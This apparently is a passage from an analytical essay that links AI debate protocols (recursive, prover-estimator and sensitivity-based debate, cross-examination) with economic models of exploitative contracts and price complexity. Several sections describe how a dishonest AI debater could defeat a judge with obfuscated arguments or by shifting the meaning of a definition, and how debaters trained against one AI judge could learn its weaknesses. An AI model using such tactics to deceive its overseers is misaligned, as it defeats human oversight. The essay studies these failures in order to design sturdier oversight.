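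When the true side's argument is flawless, the judge does equally well by applying a veto or by averaging the inspected steps, as Spiegler's buyers would with larger samples, because a single failed step puts the false side behind under either rule. The rules differ when honest arguments contain slips. Suppose 5% of the true side's steps and 10% of the false side's fail inspection. With ten checks on each side, the veto rule is 62.5% accurate and the averaging rule 65%. With a hundred checks, averaging is about 91% accurate, while the veto rule is barely more than 50% accurate, because both arguments almost always have at least one failed step.

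Averaging also has a weakness, because it favours a proof with one fatal gap over a proof with two misprints. Which rule is better depends on whether the conclusion needs every step to be correct. A claim that most studies support a drug can still be true if several of the studies are bad, but a mathematical proof fails if one of its lemmas is false. This difference is central to the debate protocols below.

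### Letting the opponent choose the step

So far the judge has picked steps at random, as a lone reader would. In a debate, the opponent has read the whole argument and can tell the judge where to look. If the opponent knows which step fails, the judge can find the error with one check, however long the argument is. The false side can also point to a step in the true argument, but the judge will find that it is sound. The judge then needs only two checks, while random sampling might need hundreds.

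Suppose the honest debater finds the flaw with probability f, and the judge checks ten random steps if the debater misses it. If one step in a hundred is flawed, the judge's accuracy is 55% at f = 0, 77% at f = 0.5 and 95% at f = 0.9. The honest debater's ability to find the flaw matters far more than the number of steps the judge can check.

Directed checking would also restore competition in Spiegler's market. If each firm could choose which of its rival's fees the buyer inspected, the buyer would always compare the two firms' highest fees. A firm would gain nothing by setting any fee below its highest, so it would make all its fees equal, and undercutting would push them down to cost. For the same reason, the debaters in the Lotto game would make all their steps equally good, and the side with the higher average would always win.

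Glazer and Rubinstein show what directed checking can achieve in a small model where the right outcome is the one that most of five facts support. Even the best rule for citing facts led to three mistakes. But the listener makes no mistakes if the first debater must name three facts that support its side and the second wins by showing that one of them doesn't. The first debater can name three such facts truthfully only if the majority support its side, so any false list includes at least one fact the second can refute. The listener has to verify only one fact.

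They mention this procedure only in passing, because their subject is how one argument counters another. It is probably the more important result for AI debate. The first debater has to commit to a claim about everything that matters, and the second directs the listener's single check to the claim where it will most weaken the first debater's case.

### Learning from what a debater chooses to show

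A judge who hears only a few arguments can also learn from which ones a debater was able to produce. In another version of Glazer and Rubinstein's model, only one debater speaks and must cite two facts in its favour. If the listener accepts any two facts, it makes a mistake in each of the ten cases where exactly two of the five facts support the speaker. The best rule requires both facts to come from the same group, either facts 1, 2 and 3 or facts 4 and 5. A speaker with three or more supporting facts always has such a pair. A speaker with exactly two has such a pair in only four of the ten cases, so the number of mistakes falls to four. The grouping helps, even though it is unrelated to the content of the facts, because a speaker with more supporting facts is more likely to meet an arbitrary requirement.

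*Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* develops this idea on a much larger scale. In its main example, a politician wants to know whether rises in the minimum wage have usually gone with higher or lower productivity. There have been 40 rises over 200 periods in various countries, and 32 of them support one side. Two economists who know all the cases each submit four examples, which the politician verifies. Both can easily find four, so the politician learns nothing from the mere fact that each found them.

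The politician can solve this by announcing an arbitrary rule in advance. The politician goes through every possible set of four periods and marks about 0.45% of them at random, separately for each economist. An economist who submits a marked set beats one who doesn't. If both submit marked sets, the winner depends on a coin toss the politician made for that pair beforehand and published with the rule. The stronger economist, with 32 examples, can form 35,960 sets, of which about 162 will be marked. The weaker economist can form only 70 and usually has no marked set. Even if the weaker economist has one, each of the stronger economist's marked sets has an even chance of beating it, and the stronger economist can look up which ones do. The politician picks the right side at least 99.99% of the time. By comparison, looking at one of the 40 wage rises at random would give the right answer 80%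 of the time.

This level of accuracy requires each economist to know which examples the other has. If they don't, the politician can rank all the sets at random for each economist and reward whoever submits the higher-ranked one. The weaker side then holds the highest-ranked set with probability 70/36,030, or about 0.2%. The error is still small, but it shrinks more slowly as the gap between the two sides grows.

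The rules look difficult to use in practice. The full table of outcomes in the example has about 65 million rows and as many columns, and the paper proves that deciding whether a perfect rule exists is NP-complete, so no efficient method is likely to work in every case. The rules also measure how many verifiable arguments a side has, which is useful only if the true side has more, so a false answer with many accurate but misleading examples would win.

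### When nobody can find the flaw

Directed checking fails if the honest debater can't tell where the flaw is. In recursive debate, debaters keep splitting a claim into parts, as in the prime-counting example. When both debaters have limited computing power, a dishonest one can split an easy question into hard parts, producing an obfuscated argument whose error neither side can locate. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* credits Beth Barnes with pointing out in 2020 that this defeats recursive debate.

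Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the problem with prime numbers. Suppose x is the product of two very large primes. Both debaters can quickly test that x is not prime, but no known method can factor it quickly on an ordinary computer. The dishonest debater says that x is prime, divides the numbers between 1 and x into intervals, and claims that none of them contains a factor. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater would have to factor x to say which. If it guesses an interval, the dishonest debater divides that interval again, and the debate will almost certainly end at a number that isn't a factor.

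The honest debater can still say that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest debater can say the same about a long and correct argument. In both cases the judge sees an argument too long to read, an opponent who can't name a faulty step, and a few inspected steps that are correct. So the judge has to go back to random sampling, and checking ten steps of a hundred-step argument with one false step again gives an accuracy of 55%.

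The prime-number example is artificial, since a judge could learn to distrust long lists of intervals when a quick test is available. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that obfuscation also "emerged naturally" in earlier debate experiments, and they suspect that training would lead to it in some settings.

None of the consumer models describes this problem, because in them the information the buyer needs already exists and the difficulty is getting it across. Spiegler's firms know their own fee lists, and a rival could know them too. In Piccione and Spiegler's market, both firms know which price is lower even when the buyer can't compare the formats. A debater facing that kind of obfuscation can answer in the same style or point to the worst step. With an obfuscated argument, even the debater who wrote it doesn't know which step is false, so communicating better with the judge doesn't help.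 To tell the two cases apart, an experimenter could reward a separate copy of the honest debater for finding the error. If the copy finds it and the judge still decides wrongly, the problem lies with the judge or the rules of the debate, but if the copy fails, a more attentive judge won't help.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues try to solve the problem by no longer requiring the honest critic to find the flaw. In their protocol, which first appeared in 2025, a prover, Alice, answers the question, and an estimator, Bob, states how likely the answer is to be "yes". Each round then works as follows.

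1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into smaller ones.
2. Bob gives probabilities for the smaller claims, including how they vary together.
3. The protocol draws a set of answers from Bob's probabilities and works out what they imply for the current claim. If this differs from Bob's earlier estimate in the direction Alice named, she gains and Bob loses. If it differs in the other direction, she loses.
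4. Alice picks one of the smaller claims for the next round.

In the last round, the protocol compares Bob's probability with the human judge's answer. Later rounds have larger rewards, so an honest Alice who loses points early can recover them once the debate reaches something the judge can check.

Suppose Alice supports a false claim with ten smaller ones, only one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob says that exactly one of the ten is false and that each is equally likely to be false, which is consistent with his view that the main claim is false. Alice now has to pick a claim on which Bob is badly wrong. She will probably pick a true one, and Bob gave it a probability of 90%, so his error is only 0.1. If she obfuscates again in the next round, the error falls to about 0.01. Alice gains almost nothing because she can't find the flaw in her own argument either.

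Bob could express the same doubts about a correct argument whose ten parts are all true. An honest Alice would again find an error of only 0.1 in each probability, although Bob's doubts together imply that a true claim is false. The protocol can therefore reward her properly only if small doubts about the parts can't add up to a large doubt about the whole. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this property ρ-stability. It requires that whenever each smaller claim has at most an ε chance of differing from the truth, the conclusion has at most a ρ · ε chance of differing from the truth.

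A chain of ten steps has ρ = 10, since a 10% doubt about each step can make it certain that one of them is false. The claim that most published studies support a drug has ρ = 4 if two thirds of them do. A quarter of the supporting studies, or one sixth of all the studies, would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so a doubt of ε about each study produces a doubt of at most 4ε about the majority, however many studies there are.

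The protocol has two guarantees. If an honest Alice can split the question in a stable way and answer all the parts, her expected reward is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels, whatever Bob does. For any strategy of Alice's, some Bob with comparable computing power can limit her average reward to 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small error term. Against such a Bob, an Alice who is right 60% of the time earns little more than 60% of the reward guaranteed to an honest one. A developer can tell from Alice's average reward whether training has worked.

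These guarantees hold only on average over many questions, and they depend on a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then finds the best response to it. The bound on Bob's computation also includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of smaller claims per round. This factor is 512 for three claims and about a billion for ten. Its growth is awkward because the protocol saves the most effort when q is much larger than ρ.

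It also rejects correct arguments for which Alice knows no stable version, including many mathematical proofs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this for the sake of safety, because the protocol can't distinguish such arguments from obfuscated ones, and they suggest using computer-checked proofs for mathematical claims. Stability was also hard to define correctly. Their July 2026 revision corrects an error in the original main theorem, which had defined stability through conditional probabilities.

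### Sampling where lies must be large

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* reaches a stronger result with a simpler procedure. Alice splits her claim into parts and says which are true. Bob can object that her argument is too sensitive, meaning ρ exceeds an agreed limit. If he is right, she loses at once. Otherwise, he picks one part at random, and the debate continues with that part until it reaches a question the judge can answer.

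Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support a claim. If the claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 papers don't support it, so a random pick from her list exposes the lie at least a quarter of the time. If she says that 50 of the 99 support it, a single error would overturn the result, and Bob wins by objecting. For other ways of combining the parts, a linear program (a standard optimisation method) computes ρ and the probability with which Bob should pick each part.

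Bob samples at random, as the lone judge did, so he never has to know which part is false. But the limit on ρ prevents Alice from hiding a lie in a single step. In effect, each of Bob's picks has at least a 1/ρ chance of landing on a false part. With the earlier veto formula, ten checks give 55% accuracy when 1% of steps are false and 97% when 25% are.

Over d levels, a single run catches a false answer with probability at least ρ^(−d). With ρ = 4, three levels and 99 parts per claim, that probability is at least 1 in 64. About 293 runs are therefore enough to catch a liar 99% of the time, while the full argument has 970,299 final questions. An honest Alice still needs a robust enough argument whose parts she can answer. If she has one, she wins every run as long as the judge makes no errors.

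The paper also proves that no protocol can do much better if the only way to learn whether a final claim is true is to ask the judge. For a chain of a hundred independent steps and ten questions to the judge, its bound limits accuracy to 55%. Random spot checks already reach that figure, so they are about as good as any protocol for obfuscated chains. Doing better requires a debater who knows something about where the flaw is, or a way for the protocol to use the judge's reasoning other than by asking questions.

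### What the protocols need from the judge

Because both protocols treat the judge as an oracle, they make no allowance for one who gets the last, simple question wrong.

Running more debates can overcome occasional random errors by the judge. Suppose the judge wrongly rejects, or wrongly accepts, 1% of final claims. If a developer dismissed Alice's answer after a single loss in 293 runs, an honest Alice would fail about 95% of the time. The developer would have to count losses instead. Over 2,000 runs, an honest Alice would lose about 20, while a dishonest Alice in the example above would lose at least about 50.

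Systematic errors are more serious. If the judge always accepts a certain kind of false claim, Alice can split her argument so that every falsehood ends in a claim of that kind. She then wins every run, so repeating the debate doesn't help.

The judge also has to recognise whether the smaller claims settle the larger one. In the example with 99 papers, someone must confirm that they are the whole literature and not a selection that suits Alice. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* lets the protocol reject any split that is hard to verify, which is safe but shifts part of the difficulty onto the judge. Both protocols also assume that a claim's meaning doesn't change between Alice stating it and the judge ruling on it, but a debater may be able to break this assumption by choosing definitions carefully.

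## Contracts that exploit limited foresight

A judge usually accepts a definition before seeing how a debater will use it. People make a similar mistake when they sign a contract without foreseeing what they will do under it. The survey *Behavioral Contract Theory* calls it "exploitative contracting" when a contract's main purpose is to profit from such mistakes. Two models from 2006, one with a single seller and one with competing sellers, show how these contracts work.

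### The free first game

*Contracting with Diversely Naive Agents* (Eliaz and Spiegler, 2006) gives the example of a casino visitor who wants to play a slot machine once and would pay up to $6 for it. After one game, the visitor is hooked and would pay up to $5 each for ten more. The casino knows this will happen. Some visitors know it too, while others are sure they will stop after one game.

The casino charges a standard price of $6 a game, but also offers a promotion that gives the first game free and ten more for $49.99. Visitors who expect to stop after one game choose the promotion, then pay $49.99 to keep playing. When they arrived, eleven games were worth no more to them than one, so they overpay by about $44. Visitors who foresee the temptation choose the standard price. They know they will stop after one game at that price, because another will seem worth only $5. The high price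 is a commitment device that keeps them from later playing more than they want to when they arrive.

In the general model, a contract sets a payment t(a) for every action a that the buyer might later take. The buyer values actions by a function u when signing and by a different function v when the time comes to act. The seller knows that the buyer's tastes will change. The buyer thinks they will stay the same with probability θ, so θ measures naivety, from 0 for a buyer who foresees the change to 1 for one who rules it out. Let aᵤ be the action the buyer would take with unchanged tastes, and aᵥ the action the buyer will really take. The buyer then values the contract at

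θ[u(aᵤ) − t(aᵤ)] + (1 − θ)[u(aᵥ) − t(aᵥ)].

Eliaz and Spiegler call aᵤ the imaginary action and aᵥ the real one. The seller collects only the payment for the real action, so it can offer a low price for the imaginary action to attract the buyer at no cost to itself. A contract is exploitative if t(aᵥ) exceeds u(aᵥ), meaning the buyer will pay more for the real action than it seemed worth when they signed.

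### Why buyers sort themselves

The seller can't see how naive a buyer is, but doesn't need to, because buyers sort themselves by the contract they choose. Under an exploitative contract, the buyer loses from the real action, so people sign only if they expect a large enough gain from the imaginary one. The more naive they are, the more weight they give to that gain and the better the contract looks. The seller also offers a commitment contract, which allows only the action that creates the most surplus under the buyer's present tastes. It charges the full value of that action, so it is worth exactly zero to every buyer, however naive. Buyers whose naivety is above a single cutoff therefore choose exploitative contracts, and the rest choose the commitment contract.

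Eliaz and Spiegler prove that the seller earns at least as much from more naive buyers as from less naive ones, and that the more naive buyers end up no better off, judged by the tastes they had when they signed. They also prove that the seller never exploits everyone. To exploit slightly warier buyers too, the seller has to offer a contract that attracts them, and more naive buyers would switch to it unless they also got better terms. Whether the seller offers any exploitative contract depends only on costs and on how tastes change, not on how common naivety is.

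In one of their examples, a credit card company lends to people who will be tempted to spend more than they now intend. Suppose the credit limit is 100 and lending costs the company 60% of the amount lent. Spending 50 is worth 50 to the borrower. When the borrower signs, spending 100 seems worth only 75, but later it will seem worth 100. If borrowers' naivety is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the company earns the most by offering two cards.

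| | Commitment card | Teaser card |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses it | Borrowers with θ below 0.6 | Borrowers with θ above 0.6 |
| Charge for spending 50 | 50 | 40 |
| Charge for spending 100 | More than 100 | 90 |
| What the borrower really spends | 50 | 100 |
| Company's profit | 20 | 30 |

The teaser card is cheaper whether the borrower spends 50 or 100, yet warier borrowers avoid it because they know which amount they would spend. Eliaz and Spiegler cite a study by Lawrence Ausubel that is consistent with this. More people accepted a card offering 4.9% interest for six months than one offering 6.9% for nine months, with the same rate afterwards. Most of those who took the shorter offer would have done better with the longer one, because they kept borrowing.

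Some borrowers escape exploitation because the company cannot see how naive each one is. By the paper's formulas, a company that could see this would exploit everyone with θ above 0.2, because it could tailor the terms to each person without having to offer anyone else better terms. DellaVigna and Malmendier (2004) assume the firm has this knowledge in a related model of contracts with an upfront fee and a price per use.

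### Hidden charges under competition

*Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2006) shows why rival sellers may not expose each other's traps, such as why a casino's competitor may not warn visitors about the promotion. In the paper's model, each firm sells a basic product and an add-on, such as a printer and its ink. Naive buyers ignore the add-on when choosing a firm, unless a firm draws their attention to it. Informed buyers expect any hidden price to be high, and can avoid the add-on with some inconvenience, for example by printing less. Firms can reveal their add-on prices for free.

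Suppose the basic product and the add-on cost nothing to make, a firm can charge at most 20 for the add-on, and avoiding the add-on costs a buyer 5. Half the buyers are naive. A firm that hides its add-on price earns 20 from each naive buyer and nothing from each informed one, or 10 on average. Under perfect competition, firms give this 10 back by cutting the price of the basic product to −10. If the basic product did cost something to make, firms would sell it at 10 below cost.

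| | Naive buyer | Informed buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Basic product | −10 | −10 |
| Add-on, or the cost of avoiding it | 20 | 5 |
| Total | 10 | −5 |

Now suppose a rival sells both products at cost and tells everyone about the hidden charge. A naive buyer who hears the warning can pay 0 at the rival or −5 at the firm with the hidden charge, and so chooses that firm. To win this buyer, the rival would have to sell at a loss. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing". A warning turns a profitable customer into an unprofitable one for whoever serves them, so no firm has a reason to give it.

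The curse applies when the share of naive buyers exceeds the cost of avoiding the add-on divided by the add-on's highest price, which here is 5/20, or a quarter. If avoiding the add-on cost 15 instead, an informed buyer would pay 5 in total at a firm with a hidden charge. A rival could then profit by announcing its prices and charging 3 in total. In equilibrium, firms would openly charge 15 for the add-on and −15 for the basic product, so all buyers would pay nothing overall. Weaker competition raises the price of the basic product but leaves the threshold unchanged.

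Above the threshold, open pricing can be an equilibrium as well as hidden charges. In the example, this happens if a single firm's announcement would reach more than half of the naive buyers, because fewer than a quarter of all buyers would then remain naive.

Hidden charges can also disappear as buyers gain experience. Suppose each buyer faces the add-on five times. If naive buyers catch on only after paying three times, the threshold in Gabaix and Laibson's condition for hidden charges rises to 42%, and the condition still holds. If they catch on after paying twice, the threshold rises to 63% and the condition fails. Gabaix and Laibson cite evidence that bank customers pay fewer such fees the longer they stay with a bank. However, banks keep getting new naive customers and inventing new fees.

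In Eliaz and Spiegler's model, the seller keeps what it takes from naive buyers, whereas in Gabaix and Laibson's, firms earn nothing extra and the money goes to informed buyers. Those buyers therefore don't want the trap removed.

### A definition that changes its meaning

Neither model is about judges, so the debate versions below are new. In the reservoir debate, suppose the reservoir holds 1,800 units of water. The town normally uses 100 units a month, evaporation takes another 20, and inflow during a drought adds only 25. The reservoir therefore loses 95 units a month and, as before, runs dry in month 19 of 24.

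In round one, the false side proposes that the reservoir "lasts" only if it meets demand in every one of the 24 months. This definition sounds strict, and both the judge and the true side accept it. In round two, the false side shows from the town's records that demand fell by 30% during the last drought. The records are accurate, but demand fell because the council had rationed water. In round three, the false side recalculates with monthly demand at 70 units. The reservoir now loses only 65 units a month and still holds 240 after two years, so it meets demand throughout and lasts by the agreed definition.

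The argument uses "demand" in two senses. In round one, the judge took it to mean what the town would normally use, but by round three it means what rationing allows. The figure of 70 is wrong for normal use, and the definition is wrong if demand means rationed use, because almost any reservoir would last if the council rationed strictly enough. If the true side attacks the figure, the false side can point to the records. If it attacks the definition instead, the false side can reply that everyone agreed to it.

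The strict wording works like the casino's free game. The judge expects to apply the definition to normal water use, which is the imaginary action. The definition would count against the side that proposed it in that case, so it looks like a concession.

A standard of proof can work the same way. A rule that only measured figures count as evidence sounds rigorous, but it excludes the true side's whole calculation, since nobody has measured a future drought. The judge may also agree to split the question into parts that all look relevant, without foreseeing that nobody will be able to answer them, as in the obfuscated arguments that Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe.

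### From buyer to judge

The casino visitor's tastes change, while the judge wants the same thing in round three as in round one and has only failed to foresee how the false side would use the definition. Eliaz and Spiegler consider a version of their model closer to the judge's case, in which buyers evaluate each outcome by the tastes they will have at the time but are wrong about how likely each outcome is. The seller can still exploit these buyers, though it may no longer be worth serving all of them. In another version, tastes change but buyer and seller agree on the odds, so the seller offers only the commitment contract and exploits nobody. The wrong forecast, rather than the change in tastes, therefore makes exploitation possible, and a judge can also forecast wrongly.

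A contract also binds a buyer who comes to regret it. A judge signs no contract and could refuse to apply the definition in round three, but some debate protocols bind the judge in practice. In recursive debate, the judge rules only on the last part of the dispute. If that part is the arithmetic in round three, the false side wins, because the arithmetic is correct. Narrowing the dispute saves the judge work but makes early concessions harder to take back.

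The sorting of buyers carries over less well to debate, because a debater faces one judge at a time and has no reason to offer a wary judge a commitment device. The judge also gets little protection from the debater's ignorance of how naive it is. If developers train debaters against the same AI judge in thousands of debates, the debaters can learn exactly which concessions it makes too easily. They are then more like the credit card company that can see each borrower's naivety, and can profitably exploit a much warier judge than they could without that knowledge.

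Using bait may carry more risk in debate, however. Eliaz and Spiegler point out that if some buyers' tastes really do stay the same, the seller sometimes has to honour the low price for the imaginary action. Traps are then less profitable, and the seller sets them only for more naive buyers. Similarly, the false side's strict definition would count against it if the judge kept the ordinary meaning of "demand".

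### Who gains by exposing the trap

The market and the debate differ most in what happens when someone exposes a trap. Informed printer buyers prefer the firm with the hidden charge because naive buyers subsidise them. A judge who sees that a debater has changed the meaning of "demand" gets no subsidy and has no reason to favour that debater. The debate is also zero-sum, so the opponent has a strong reason to point out the change. The curse of debiasing therefore does not apply to a debater who cares only about winning.

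The opponent still has to notice the trap, and the judge has to believe the warning. Suppose the true side notices with probability s, the judge upholds its objection with probability b, and the false side wins unless both happen. Let A be the judge's accuracy when the false side uses no trap. When sides are assigned, the false side picks whichever approach works better for it, so

accuracy = the smaller of A and s · b.

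If A is 75%, s is 0.9 and b is 0.8, the false side sets the trap and accuracy falls from 75% to 72%. If the true side notices only half the traps, so that s is 0.5, accuracy falls to 40%. If s · b is raised above A, the false side no longer gains from setting the trap.

If debaters choose their own answers, a 72% chance that an honest debater beats a liar is enough to keep both honest, but at 40% both would lie. Honesty is harder to sustain if a debater also gains a margin, beyond the win itself, from a wrong verdict. Even at 72%, a debater would lie if that margin were worth more than about 0.8 of a win.

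The judge also has to reject baseless warnings, because the false side can accuse the true side of changing a definition when it hasn't. If the judge upholds such accusations with probability g, the false side can win at least that often, so accuracy can't exceed 1 − g, and a judge who believes every warning is as easy to exploit as one who believes none.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* gives some idea of when warnings work. In its experiments, an AI critic could agree or disagree with a stronger model's answer to a coding or logic problem. In three of the five pairings of debater and judge, adding the critic made the judge 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to endorse a wrong answer. In those pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge,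 and the judge did much less checking after hearing the critic and treated its disagreement as testimony. Five pairings are too few to show whether the critic's ability or the judge's checking matters more, especially as both were lacking in the same two pairings. A judge may also find it harder to check whether a word has changed its meaning than to run a program on a suggested input. If weaker AI judges generally fail to correct their judgments through debate, as *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports, b may be low for them even when the objection is sound.

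Warnings can also backfire. Gabaix and Laibson mention that a buyer who hears about one firm's add-on might start to worry only about that firm's charges, which would discourage firms from raising the subject. A judge might similarly take a debater's complaint about the word "demand" as a sign that the debater has no better arguments.

The true side may also have a reason to delay its warning. If it objects in round one, it gets a clearer definition and the debate continues, and it has a 75% chance of winning in the example. If it waits until round three, it wins if the judge upholds the objection, which happens with probability b. It should wait if b is 0.8 and object immediately if b is 0.6. If the judge is reluctant to revise earlier rulings, the true side needs to foresee the trap in round one, which may be as hard for it as for the judge.

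### Questioning an earlier copy

AI debaters can be copied, which allows a remedy that is unavailable with people. In an interview with Filan (2021), Beth Barnes, who had tested debate rules on human players at OpenAI, describes saving a copy of a debater partway through a debate so that the opponent can question it later. The copy doesn't know what has happened since, so debaters have to keep their story consistent. Barnes says this was one of the things that made the approach look much more promising.

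In the reservoir debate, the true side could ask the false side's round-one copy whether "demand" means demand under rationing. If the copy says no, the figure of 70 is wrong. If it says yes, the true side can object that the council wanted to know about normal use. The copy can't choose the answer that suits the later argument, because it doesn't know which point the true side will attack. It could answer at random, but the true side can ask several copies. If five copies each choose between yes and no with equal probability, they all agree only about 6% of the time, and any disagreement is evidence of evasion.

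Cross-examination therefore reduces the need for foresight. Nobody has to notice in round one that "demand" is ambiguous, as long as someone thinks to ask about it later. In theory, if the debaters have unlimited computing power, cross-examination also extends what a judge with limited computing power can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions may be exponentially long.

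The method requires developers to store and run the extra copies, and the judge has to read their answers and recognise a contradiction. Honest debaters may also contradict themselves on obscure points. If two honest copies disagree on 5% of borderline questions, an opponent who asks twenty of them has a 64% chance of finding at least one disagreement. The judge therefore has to decide which contradictions matter. Holland and colleagues extend cross-examination to look for discrepancies that persist over several rounds, which is more thorough but makes more work for the verifier.

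Cross-examination works against a debater who knows what it means and is hiding it. It doesn't help with obfuscated arguments, because the earlier copy of the debater doesn't know where the flaw is either. It also doesn't stop a debater who planned the whole trap from the start. The round-one copy would then know the plan and could consistently say that "demand" means demand under rationing. The true side would learn what the definition meant, but only after the judge had accepted it.

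Experimenters can only approximate the method with human debaters. They might send a teammate out after round one and later ask them what a term meant, or restart the debate from the ambiguous statement with its meaning fixed. Restarting takes time, and it depends on debaters not using it to escape a losing position.

Barnes also suggests using separate monitors to watch for suspicious tactics, and letting debaters argue about whether a claim relies on a dubious method of persuasion. These measures are simpler to implement than saved copies, but the monitors can be fooled too. Barnes thinks many of the obvious problems with debate can be fixed, but is unsure whether the method works overall.

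### Letting the judge reopen earlier rulings

If the judge can reopen earlier rulings, a planned trap is no longer binding. A judge who learned in round three that "demand" meant demand under rationing could withdraw the definition and ask again what the council wanted to know.

But a judge who may reopen any ruling has to remember all of them and how they fit together. The losing side will also want to reopen something in every debate. A single return to round one can double the length of a ten-round debate, and without a limit on reopening, the debate could go on forever.

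A fee could discourage baseless requests to reopen a ruling. Suppose a debater who is about to lose can reopen the ruling by paying its opponent a fraction of the value of a win. If the judge upholds sound objections 80% of the time and baseless ones 30% of the time, any fee between 0.3 and 0.8 of a win deters only the baseless ones. Like Eliaz and Spiegler's seller, the designer doesn't need to know which debaters have sound objections, because they reveal this by choosing whether to pay. But the method depends on a judge who can tell sound objections from baseless ones. If the two figures were 40% and 35%, a fee set slightly too high would deter sound objections as well.

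The right to reopen should also apply only to the judge's rulings, not to the debaters' statements. Otherwise the false side could respond to an objection by withdrawing its definition and proposing another ambiguous one. If its statements stay on the record, cross-examination can establish what the false side meant, and the judge can then decide whether to keep the definition.

None of this settles what the original question meant. The council may have intended to ration water and wanted to know whether the reservoir would last if it did. Neither debater can establish this by argument, so someone has to ask the council, preferably before the first round of debate.

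## How obscure arguments become in equilibrium

"Complexity" can mean at least three measurable things. It can be the share of offers in formats that buyers find hard to compare, as in Piccione and Spiegler's model, or the variance of quality across an offer's parts, as in Spiegler's sampling model. It can also be a single number for how much an offer reduces the number of informed buyers.

An argument can be high on one measure and low on the others. The reservoir calculation with the invented spring is in a style the judge can compare and is as easy to read as an honest calculation, but its quality is very uneven. Four hundred pages of accurate tables contain no bad step, but few judges would still be following the debate after reading them.

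| Measure | How to measure it in a debate | What changes it in the market models |
|---|---|---|
| Share of hard-to-compare formats | Show judges pairs of arguments and record how often they can compare them | Rises from 1/2 to 2/3 when a regulator merges two simple formats |
| Variance of quality across parts | Have experts grade every step | Rises from 0.08 with two firms to 0.17 with three, and approaches 0.25 with many |
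| Scalar complexity | Ask judges afterwards what the dispute turned on, and count those who know | Rises with the number of firms, but does not fall when buyers become more sophisticated |

None of these measures is enough by itself to tell how badly buyers fare. When the regulator merges the simple formats, complexity and prices rise together. But in the sampling market, variance triples while buyers keep getting half the surplus, and with scalar complexity, nearly every firm can be complex while prices fall almost to cost.

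### Why more sellers can mean more complexity

*Strategic price complexity in retail financial markets* (Carlin, 2009) models firms that choose both a price and how complex to make it. Buyers who take the trouble to study the market learn every price, but complexity keeps some buyers from doing so, and they pick a firm at random. These buyers can see how complex the market is as a whole but not which firms are responsible, so they can't avoid those firms. As competition increases, firms add more complexity, and buyers may end up much worse off.

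*A More General Model of Price Complexity* (Chioveanu, 2018) uses a version with two levels of complexity to show why the number of firms matters. Informed buyers all go to the cheapest firm, while confused buyers spread evenly over all n firms. An extra confused buyer therefore brings any firm 1/n of a sale on average, while an extra informed buyer brings it a sale only if it is the cheapest. A firm prefers confusion whenever its chance of being cheapest is below 1/n.

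With two firms, this is true of the dearer half of prices. With ten, a firm whose price is lower than 70% of the prices its rivals might charge still has only a 4% chance of being cheapest, well below one in ten, so it chooses complexity too. If each complex price confuses the same number of buyers, as Carlin assumes, the share of complex prices is

n^(−1/(n−1)),

which is 50% with two firms, 77% with ten and 95% with a hundred. The logic resembles that of the sampling market, where a middling fee also stopped attracting anyone once there were many banks.

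The effect on prices depends on how confusion builds up. Buyers may get used to jargon, so that each additional complex price confuses fewer of them than the last, or they may become overloaded, so that each confuses more. The figures below are calculated from Chioveanu's assumptions for the case where nobody can compare prices if every firm uses complex pricing. Buyers value the product at 1, and it costs nothing to make.

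| Firms | Each complex price adds half as much confusion as the last | Each adds the same | Each adds twice as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% complex, average price 0.89 | 50% complex, 0.75 | 33% complex, 0.56 |
| 10 | 87% complex, 1.00 | 77% complex, 0.80 | 63% complex, 0.16 |
| 100 | 98% complex, 1.00 | 95% complex, 0.96 | 91% complex, 0.01 |

In the last column, complexity nearly triples while the price falls almost to zero. When 91 of a hundred firms are complex, nine are still clear, and each clear firm removes about half of the remaining confusion. In the first column, a handful of complex prices confuses nearly everyone, and a few clear firms can't undo it. This implies, as Chioveanu points out, that buyers who learn from exposure to jargon may do worse in a crowded market than buyers who become overloaded.

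Educating buyers lowers prices but doesn't make them less complex. Suppose two firms compete under the middle column's rule, and a financial literacy programme enables 60% of buyers to compare prices however complex they are. The average price falls from 0.75 to 0.30, but firms still make their prices complex half the time. A regulator who judged the programme by the clarity of prices would therefore think it had failed.

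### Markets that stay uncompetitive

In Carlin's model, buyers understand either the whole market or none of it. In *Price Competition with Consumer Confusion*, Chioveanu and Zhou (2013) let buyers compare some prices but not others. Each firm presents its price in one of two formats, called frames A and B. Everyone can compare two prices in frame A. Some buyers can't compare a price in A with one in B, and if B is complex, some can't compare two prices in B either. With two firms, their model is a special case of Piccione and Spiegler's.

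With more firms, a buyer may be able to compare some offers but not others. Chioveanu and Zhou assume that buyers reject any offer that is more expensive than another they can compare it with, then choose at random among the rest. Suppose firms can state prices in two formats, A and B. All buyers can compare two prices in A, but none can compare a price in A with one in B. Adding firms eventually drives prices toward cost if all buyers can also compare two prices in B, but not if half of buyers can't make that comparison.

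| Firms | B is simple: share using B, average price | B confuses half of buyers: share using B, average price |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50%, 0.50 | 67%, 0.67 |
| 3 | 50%, 0.38 | 69%, 0.60 |
| 10 | 50%, 0.01 | 83%, 0.55 |
| Very many | 50%, 0 | Almost 100%, 0.50 |

A firm can avoid comparison by using a different frame from its rivals only when it has few rivals. With ten firms and two frames, several firms almost always share each frame and undercut each other within it. A complex frame still protects a firm when all its rivals use it, so firms move to it as their number grows. Prices then never fall to cost, even if the complex frame is only slightly complex. This holds even if confused buyers favor the simple frame, as long as some of them don't.

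Chioveanu and Zhou also prove that an additional firm can raise the average price, though the increase can be very small. If two complex prices confuse everyone and differing frames confuse 5% of buyers, the average price is 0.098 with two firms, 0.099 with four and 0.080 with ten. The more important result is that a markup remains however many firms enter.

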